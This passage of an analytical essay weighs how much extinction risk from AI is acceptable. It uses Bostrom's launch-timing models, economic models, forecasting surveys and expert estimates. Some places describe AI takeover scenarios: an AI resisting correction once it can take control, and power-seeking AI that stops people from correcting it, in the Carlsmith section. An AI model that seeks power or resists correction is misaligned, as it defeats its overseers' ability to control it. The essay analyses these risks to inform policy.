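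All of this assumes that only superintelligence can deliver the longer lives. If other medical research could do so, people would lose much less by waiting. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Existing people would then lose less by waiting 50 years for a safer launch than they now would by waiting ten. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) is still several decades away. The main results leave it out, so they favour an early launch more than they would if they gave it a reasonable probability.

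### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the most elaborate of Bostrom's models, safety no longer improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on weaker systems and on theory, so their progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year. As the easier problems run out, progress would return to its earlier pace for several years and then become very slow.

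If that is right, the most useful time to pause is just after developers reach AGI and before they deploy it widely. The best pause in the model usually lasts for months or a few years. Hurrying through the earlier stage can also be worthwhile, when an extra year reduces the risk by less. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario AGI is five years away by default, and for some starting levels of risk the best launch date is only 1.3 years from now.

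During the pause, developers would also learn how dangerous their system is. Bostrom supposes that they begin with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time their work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan then depends on the results, with developers launching fairly soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they can't reliably show whether a system meets a threshold between the two.

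The advice depends on two assumptions in the model. The system must be harmless while developers study it, since all the danger in the model comes at launch, and someone must be able to delay that launch. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. If either assumption is wrong, hurrying towards AGI brings the danger closer without securing the pause that was meant to justify hurrying. Slowing down earlier would then be worth more than it is in the model.

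### Greater wealth

Economists have instead mostly asked how much risk people should accept to become richer. Jones models AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time to run the AI in this model depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A stripped-down version of the problem shows why. Suppose society runs AI for T years and then stops, keeping the wealth it has gained. Its chance of surviving is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly extinction risk, and its consumption c has grown at a rate γ. If u(c) is the well-being that consumption provides, society should continue as long as

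u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < γ / δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money. The right-hand side is the growth gained per unit of risk. For example, growth might be 10% a year, the extinction risk 1% a year, and a year of life currently worth six times a year's consumption.

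| Curvature of well-being | How long to run AI | Total extinction risk | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount) | 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 1.6 times today's |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 1.3 times today's |

Every row uses the same facts about AI, but the acceptable total risk ranges from 2.4% to 33% depending on the attitude to wealth.

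The example also shows a weakness in the level rule. A yearly limit does little to limit the total danger unless something also determines when the danger ends. If AI adds only a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, no more than the background risk, then with a curvature of 1 society should run it for 940 years, which adds up to a 61% chance of extinction.

When the curvature is above 1, wealth can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. In the example with a curvature of 2, today's well-being is six-sevenths of the maximum, so even unlimited wealth could not justify a one-off extinction risk above 14%. But the ceiling applies to each year of life, and AI might also add years. If it doubled everyone's remaining lifespan as well, the limit would rise to 57%. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones likewise found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality. This accounts for much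 of the difference between Bostrom and the economists. In Bostrom's model people gain additional years, which lose value slowly or not at all, while the economists mostly model gains in consumption, which can lose value very fast.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate one of the lowest limits. Their benevolent planner can either forgo transformative AI and keep growth at 1.75% a year, or accept an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30% for ever. With a 3% discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner takes the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (The text prints 0.0028%, but the results give a probability of 0.0028.) With a curvature of 1 the limit is 45%, and with a curvature of 2 it is about 0.001%. With a curvature of 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certainty,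 because the value of success becomes infinite.

They also consider dangers that arrive later. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly danger instead rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum and never goes away, the planner would accept a maximum of no more than about 0.009%. The level rule allows 0.1% a year, more than ten times that limit. With a curvature of 1, the planner would accept up to 1.7% a year, so the same rule would be far too strict.

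The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live today, an assumption that gets little attention in the paper. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to stay alive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If so, someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on a dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, people this far above subsistence already have 99.5% of the greatest well-being that wealth can bring, so hardly any risk is worth taking for the rest. If today's consumption were 50 times subsistence instead, the same calculation would give a limit of about 9% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 1% at a curvature of 2.

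Their broader conclusion is more convincing than the number. Society should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk, and spending on AI safety looks far too low. But the claim that a realistic planner would accept almost no risk in return for wealth assumes that people already have so much that more would barely benefit them. The calculation also leaves out an end to disease and old age, which could be AI's main benefit.

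Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that there is usually no real trade-off between growth and long-run survival, because richer societies spend more on protection. Even the expectation of faster growth can lower risk today, since a more valuable future justifies stricter precautions now. This argument depends on governments responding sensibly, and it doesn't rule out that a single technology could kill everyone before societies are rich enough to become careful.

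### What a year's delay must achieve

A more direct way to compare these views is to ask how much a year's delay must reduce existential risk to be worthwhile. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) writes that a one-year delay that reduced extinction risk by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point would not. His threshold must therefore lie between 0.1 and ten percentage points per year of delay.

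If AI would prevent every death and each life counted equally, then at the current death rate a year's delay would be about as bad for existing people as a 0.75-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. A decade's delay would mean about 620 million deaths that AI would have prevented, while a one-point reduction in extinction risk would save about 82 million lives in expectation, so on these assumptions Barnett is right to reject that trade.

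In online debates among people who follow AI risk closely, proposed rates range from 0.002% to 1%. Defenders of a figure near 1% argue that it reflects how societies behave. Governments and households spend far more on health care than on preventing existential catastrophes, and falling birth rates and rising public debt suggest that few people put the distant future first. Critics usually reply that societies also spend very little on defeating old age, and that most parents would value their children's survival well above living to 130 themselves, which suggests a rate of about 0.1%.

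The reply is flawed, though, because the case for preferring to save the young depends partly on their having more years left. If AI could give everyone another thousand years, an 80-year-old would lose about as much by dying as a child would.

The case for 0.01% is a guess about what governments would accept if they faced the choice openly. It is hard to imagine a cabinet voting for a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction to get AGI a year sooner. But governments have lived for decades with nuclear risks that they could have reduced by making some sacrifices.

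The lowest figure, 0.002%, is for someone who cares strongly about the long-term future and counts ordinary deaths as the only harm from delay. The same person would accept 0.1% if they also counted the chance that a war, pandemic or other upheaval during the delay would leave the world less able to handle AI. So two of the figures differ fiftyfold because of what people count as a harm from delay, not because of how much they value human life.

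The acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed rate of safety improvement. If safety improves by 10% a year, the risk falls by about a tenth over the next year, which gives the following thresholds.

| Reduction that justifies a year's delay | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait from a 10% starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10% | none |
| 0.1 points | 1% | 23 years |
| 0.01 points | 0.1% | 46 years |
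| 0.002 points | 0.02% | 62 years |

One objection to the 1% rate is that the risk compounds. If humanity accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress, its chance of dying out within a century would be 63%.

Defenders answer that people would make this trade only once, because a successful launch ends the delay that justified the risk. In the table, someone using the 1% rate launches at a risk of 10% and then takes no further risk, so their total never approaches 63%. This answer assumes that later systems won't present the same choice. If each new generation brings its own danger and its own reasons for haste, a hundred such decisions at 1% each would carry a combined risk of 63%. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that permit a certain amount of danger every year with no end date.

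Someone who accepts the 1% rate can still support slowing down. On Greenblatt's estimates, described in the previous section, ten years of coordinated safety work would cut takeover risk by an average of almost seven percentage points a year, enough to justify most of the delay at any of the proposed rates. Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the chance. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that a halt would interrupt the same process for AI.

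That process requires people to survive the early failures. Growiec and Prettner make the standard counterargument that an AI able to take control would resist correction, so its designers would have to get its aims right the first time. Experience with weaker systems could still help them, and Barnett is encouraged by how much better models have become at following their users' wishes. Much of this disagreement is about what a year of delay would achieve, so agreeing on the value of a life would not resolve it.

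### Future generations

On an impersonal view, the benefits of AI to people alive today count for almost nothing. Barnett traces this argument to Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity survives and spreads through space, the future could contain more than 10²³ human lives. A year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, less than a quadrillionth of that number. Reducing extinction risk by one part in a quadrillion would therefore justify a year's delay.

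This doesn't imply that people should wait forever, because background risk still limits how long they should wait. The impersonal view leads back to the calculation that counts only survival, in which the acceptable launch risk was about 1% with Binder's inputs. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about whether to accept a risk of 1% or 19%, because one cares only about people now alive and the other cares about everyone who might ever live.

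Barnett rejects the impersonal argument as applied to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave Earth without any civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps colonise space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would still be a disaster for eight billion people. On this view, the lives that AI might end should be compared with the lives it might save, and the two numbers are similar.

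The argument requires the AI civilisation to be worth roughly as much as the human one it replaced. Barnett thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems would have moral value, and sees no reason to suppose that only biological minds count. That may be correct, but rough equality is a demanding assumption when so many future lives are at stake. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI civilisation would contain nothing of value would mean an expected loss of 10²⁰ lives, vastly more than the present population. To offset that loss, there would have to be a comparable chance that the AI civilisation would be better than ours. People who judge the future by human values have some reason to doubt this, since a system that had just killed everyone would probably not share those values.

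Barnett's second argument doesn't depend on machine consciousness. A delay matters to the distant future only if it has a lasting and predictable effect, and people struggle to forecast the results of a housing policy over 30 years. If a halt merely postponed an AI-controlled world by a decade, its influence might disappear over millions of years. This is a serious problem for the claim that delay has astronomical benefits that can be calculated precisely, but less of one for the simpler claim that extinction is permanent and that people who avoid it can still correct their other mistakes.

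The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper from the other direction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present the case for haste and, if challenged, reply that it merely follows from one perspective. Häggström finds this especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the importance of future generations. In 2013, for instance, Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives or more. By that standard, even a reduction that small would more than justify a year's delay.

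The charge of evasion seems a little harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction early and acknowledges that existential risk is central on the impersonal view. But Häggström also argues that Bostrom misrepresents the existing people he claims to serve. Many of them want their descendants to have a future, or humanity to continue, whether or not they live to see it. Bostrom's section on caring for others covers only people who are already alive.

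Even modest concern for humanity's survival changes the result considerably. In Bostrom's waiting model, suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The launch date that maximizes existing people's expected lifespan is then about four months away, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of that lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait more than ten years, which would reduce the risk to 7%, and still expect to live for about a thousand years. Expected lifespan changes slowly around its peak, so even mostly self-interested people can reduce the risk a lot by giving up a small share of what they hope to gain.

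Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would recognise their own preferences in the model. If they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. Even if people are confused about what is good for them, Häggström regards overriding them at such a risk as unacceptable paternalism. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

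This objection concerns who has the right to take the gamble, so adjusting the inputs to an expected-value calculation cannot answer it. Bostrom compares the gamble to surgery, but surgery normally requires the patient's consent. Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders and company heads will decide, and they think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk.

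## Estimates of background risk and AI risk from records and forecasts

Most of the examples so far have assumed a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Applying the rule requires real estimates of both. Except for natural disasters, these estimates are judgements, and they sometimes differ by more than a factor of 100.

### Natural dangers

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) based their estimate on how long humans have already survived, because there are no past human extinctions to count. This method covers all natural dangers, including any unknown ones.

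Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction risk of one in 87,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long. At one in 14,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. Counting from an earlier starting point gives a lower upper limit on the annual risk.

| Length of the record | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
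|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one-in-870,000 figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite comes from the longest record, the two million years that the human lineage has survived. That record somewhat understates the risk of extinction, because several human species died out during that time.

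A more serious worry is that only species that have survived can study their past. If intelligent beings need a long time to develop science, then any who can study fossils will find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by assuming that a species must pass some further step, such as acquiring language or writing, before it can develop science.

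If the step happens at random, the bias is small. Suppose species typically died out after 1,000 years and the step usually took a million years. Nearly all of the few species that took the step before dying out would have done so unusually early, so they would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, far shorter than the one humans look back on. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the "almost certainly" limit for the 200,000-year record by about a fifth and the "probably" limit by about 60%.

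The argument fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because then every observer would see a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. The timing seems to have varied a lot, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

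Other records are consistent with the limits. Even the highest cited extinction rate for mammals is about one in 560,000 a year, and asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike roughly every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits, since by one estimate they happen once every 17,000 years. But people in southern Africa seem to have thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years.

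Natural extinction risk is therefore probably about 0.001% a year or less, a hundredth of the 0.1% in the examples. This limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Air travel could make a natural disease more dangerous than it was for scattered bands of hunters, and nuclear weapons are too new for the fossil record to reflect their danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, with those odds, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk.

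### Ord's estimates

The most widely used figures for human-made dangers come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They are Ord's own judgements of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and he intends them only as rough guides to scale. He puts nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at one in 30 and AI at one in ten. He puts unforeseen human-made dangers at one in 30 and a remaining group at one in 50. Including some smaller risks, the total is about one in six.

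If the dangers are independent and spread evenly over the century, Ord's AI risk is about 0.105% a year and all the other risks total about 0.09%. On these estimates, AI is almost exactly at the level rule's limit.

But more than half of the 0.09% comes from the two catch-all categories, for which Ord had the least evidence. Without them, background risk falls to about 0.04% a year and AI risk is almost three times as large. If background risk includes only natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, as in McAleese's narrower list, AI risk is more than thirty times as large. Even someone who accepts all of Ord's figures must therefore decide whether unidentified dangers should count towards the amount of risk AI may add.

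### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to improve on individual guesses. Between June and October, 89 specialists and 80 "superforecasters" made predictions about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics.

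The participants worked first alone and then in teams, where they debated and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' answers. This encourages effort, but it rewards people for knowing the consensus even if the consensus is wrong.

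*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the total chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table lists the results for the main dangers beside Ord's estimates, which also include permanent losses short of extinction.

| Danger | Ord, within a century | Specialists, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
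|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates differ eightfold for AI and a hundredfold for engineered pandemics, but both groups consider AI the most likely of the three to cause extinction. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. One participating superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI came from different expectations of how powerful it would become this century. The superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%, when the organisers asked them to assume that people would build AGI by 2070.

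Others doubted that anything could kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in. Some forecasters thought that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt down people in remote places. But this argument applies only to extinction. An AI that took permanent control and left some people alive would still have caused an existential catastrophe, but the tournament's extinction question did not count that outcome.

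The participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one by 2100 and AI about 2%, the reverse of their ranking for extinction. By their estimates, about one AI catastrophe in six would lead to extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. AI therefore looks less important relative to other dangers when they are compared by the chance of mass deaths rather than extinction.

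*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the same institute, shows that experts' estimates depend strongly on the pace of AI progress. It questioned a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale at 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%, with a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. AI accounts for about two-thirds of the total danger in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow case.

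On this panel's figures, the level rule permits development in the slow world and forbids it in the rapid one. The slow world already looks unlikely in late 2026, because AI is doing a growing share of the work of building its successors.

### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading venues. In one question, they asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the 1,321 people who answered it in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other wordings produced medians of up to 10%.

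The mean (16%) is about three times the median (5%) because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean in an expected-value calculation.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers about their attitudes to AI without asking for probabilities, and one of its members concluded that most are not especially concerned about an existential threat (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the survey that did ask for probabilities, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation or fraud, which they regard as nearly certain.

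*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. The survey asked about policy, so this result can't be used as a risk estimate. Someone might want slower progress because of unemployment or concentrated power, and someone who thinks extinction quite likely might oppose a slowdown because they expect it to fail.

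People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. At a February 2026 meeting of leading people in the field, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, also 25%, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a figure of roughly 50% in TIME in October 2026. A month later, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in the Hinton Lectures of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Both spoke after a summer of incidents that had made many people more worried.

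The highest figure is the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75%, which applies only to development at full speed. An estimate that also covers slower and safer paths should be lower, so the gap between 75% and Samotsvety's 25% doesn't by itself show a disagreement.

Such disagreements may also shrink if developers slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies that either race or follow a common rule on pace. The common rule reduces the risk to 5.8% when the full-speed risk is set at 75%, and to 3.8% when it is set at 25%. If the model correctly estimates how much safety work achieves, people who disagree threefold about the danger of racing could nearly agree about the danger that remains under the common rule.

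### Putting the figures side by side

A probability P over T years corresponds to an average yearly hazard of −ln(1 − P)/T. This is the exact hazard in every year if the danger stays constant, but only an average for a launch risk.

The safest way to compare AI with other dangers is to use figures from the same people, who presumably made the same allowances for both. The ranges in the table reflect two ways of estimating the other dangers in the tournament, by adding up the separate forecasts or by subtracting the AI forecast from the total.

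| Forecasters and event | AI, average per year | Other dangers, average per year | Is AI the larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.105% | 0.09% | Slightly |
| Specialists, extinction | 0.039% | 0.020–0.040% | Equal or double |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.005% | 0.001–0.008% | Depends on the method |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity killed | 0.03% | 0.08–0.09% | No |
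| 2026 panel, slow progress, a tenth killed | 0.03% | about 0.06% | No |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress, a tenth killed | 0.14% | about 0.08% | Yes |

The two methods disagree because the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for total risk. The superforecasters' separate forecasts for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters add up to about 0.09% by 2100. Subtracting their AI forecast from their forecast for total risk leaves 0.62%, about seven times as much. They may have been allowing for dangers that the organisers didn't list, or they may have been inconsistent about very small numbers. AI is about four times as dangerous as everything else together on the first figure, but less dangerous on the second. A regulator who took these forecasts at face value could not tell whether the level rule allowed development.

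Several AI estimates have no matching figure for other dangers, so the best available comparison is with Ord's background risk of 0.09% a year. One version of Grace's question covered only the next hundred years, and the median answer was again 5%, or about 0.05% a year, a little over half of Ord's figure. The February 2026 median of 25% by 2100 comes to 0.39% a year, more than four times Ord's figure.

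The most alarming judgements exceed it under almost any interpretation. Irving's 50% would still be about 0.7% a year if spread over a whole century. Christiano described the risk as "high" over a stated period but gave no number. If "high" meant only 10% over that period, the risk would be 3.5% a year.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that the 75% estimate corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Spread evenly over the 18 months that the AI Futures Project assumes, this implies a 60% chance of catastrophe in the first year. All plausible estimates of background risk are far lower.

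AI risk clearly exceeds background risk in the estimates of most people who work on AI safety, and in the 2026 panel's estimates if progress is rapid. It does not in the median estimate from Grace's survey, measured against Ord's benchmark, or in superforecasters' estimates of mass deaths. The estimates from Ord and the tournament's specialists are close enough to background risk that a small change in what counts as background risk changes whether AI risk exceeds it.

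Some years can also be much more dangerous than the average for a century. In the rapid scenario, the 2026 panel gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe before the end of 2030. That is about 0.22% a year, compared with an average of 0.11% between 2050 and 2100. If most of Ord's 10% fell in a single decade, AI would add about 1% a year during that decade, eleven times his background risk.

In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, compared with 0.5% for nuclear war. Based on those estimates, the level rule would have let development continue through the 2020s, even though they expected the AI risk to grow later.

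Under the waiting rule, even the superforecasters' low figure could justify some delay. If a launch carried a 0.38% risk and other dangers added 0.001% a year, waiting would improve humanity's chances as long as safety work removed more than about 0.3% of the launch risk each year.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Some of the spread in these figures comes from who chose to answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a version of Grace's question was about 50%, compared with 16% in the original survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to self-selection, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed. The 59 people at the February meeting were there partly because they already worked on existential risk.

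Selection affected the tournament too. About 42% of its specialists and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes similar worries that Grace's survey may have been biased towards alarm. The bias could be large, because most researchers invited to such surveys don't reply, and those who fear AI may be more willing to answer.

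Selection can also lower survey estimates of AI risk. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and a survey of people who publish AI research would then miss them. It is also unclear whether an unselected group would give better answers, since a random sample of engineers would include many who had barely thought about the question.

The format of the question can matter more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, with examples of very rare events, the median was one in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is larger than any difference between experts.

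Experts are probably less suggestible, but they can still be influenced. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant who put the extinction risk at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme view and were reluctant to exceed it. A group that clusters around 3% or 5% after reading such a list provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

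Forecasts can also look comparable when they define the event slightly differently and so are not. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a low single-digit percentage chance, or less, of far larger disasters if progress was slow. Because the 10% and 62% figures include disasters much smaller than existential ones, neither should be used in a rule about existential risk.

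### Whether the forecasters have been right

No one has a record of predicting extinctions. The closest substitute is to check whether the people with the most accurate short-range forecasts agree about the long-range dangers. The organisers published scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* for the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

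Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The whole group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer medians to individual forecasts.

The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the rest. This does not support the idea that good forecasters know AI is safe, but the test is weak because many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen.

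The results for AI were more informative. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of about 10% to the actual outcomes, and specialists about 25%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate all technology.

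This probably means that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of AI extinction is too low. It more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070, which looks much more likely now than it did in 2022. Raising the estimate to 1% would bring their average annual AI risk to about 0.013%, which is more than their figures for all other dangers under either method but only about a seventh of Ord's background risk.

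People who are more worried about AI have sometimes predicted its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts were mostly accurate for tests of AI's ability to do AI research. This counts in their favour only to a limited extent, because someone can predict exactly how capable a system will be and still be wrong about whether it will try to seize power or whether people could stop it.

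The next few years may not resolve the dispute either. The forecasters most and least concerned about AI disagreed widely about extinction but gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both groups expect much the same events in the near term, those events can't do much to show which group is right. Some critics conclude that policy should ignore such long-range estimates.

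### When AI makes the other dangers worse

Even perfect forecasts would still need to be sorted into background risk and AI risk. When AI makes an existing danger worse, the increase counts as AI risk, but few surveys have asked people to estimate it separately.

How much AI adds to pandemic risk could decide the comparison between AI risk and background risk. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one of the critical capabilities until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. If the same multiple applied to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, AI would add between 0.03 and 0.14 percentage points a year to existential risk through such pandemics alone. The upper figure is more than his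 whole background risk. The multiple may not apply, because most epidemics are far from existential and helping a terrorist cause one is easier than helping them kill everyone.

Nuclear weapons raise the same issue, because a war that began when an AI system misread a radar signal would count as a nuclear catastrophe in some forecasts and an AI catastrophe in others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security practitioners, found urgent concern about bringing AI into nuclear systems.

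Members of the 2026 panel disagreed about how much of the world's catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. Those who attributed most of it to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave AI a smaller share thought that the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own. Some of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore be about which disasters to count as AI risk.

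If the risk AI adds through other dangers is counted as background risk, the level rule allows more direct risk from AI as AI makes those other dangers worse. Suppose background risk is 0.09% a year, AI directly adds 0.08 percentage points, and AI also raises the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.07 points. AI's full contribution is then 0.15 points, which is above the background level, so development should halt. If a regulator instead counts the extra pandemic risk as background, AI appears to add 0.08 points against a background of 0.16%, and development can continue.

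The obvious remedy is to set background risk at the level it would have been without advanced AI. This level becomes harder to estimate every year, because governments and laboratories already use AI and nobody can observe a world in which they don't. Estimates from before 2022 avoid most of this problem, but they don't reflect anything else that has changed since, including wars and advances in biotechnology. A regulator would have to ask forecasters to estimate the danger with and without further AI development, then compare the danger that development adds with the danger without it.

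## What tests and incidents add to the speculative case

The forecasts in the previous section are overall judgements, so it is hard to tell how a new fact should change them. Another approach is to break the danger into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Tests and incidents can then settle some of the steps, and readers can see which estimates are still guesses.

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system that can plan would find power useful for almost any goal. If its goals differed from what people wanted, it might try to gain power over them and stop them from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

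### Six steps and one number

The table gives Carlsmith's six premises in shortened form, with the original probabilities and the state of the evidence in late 2026.

| Step | What it claims, by 2070 | Probability in 2021 | Evidence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | Mostly measured |
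| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build it | 80% | Mostly measured |
| Difficulty | Systems that would never seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | Partly supported |
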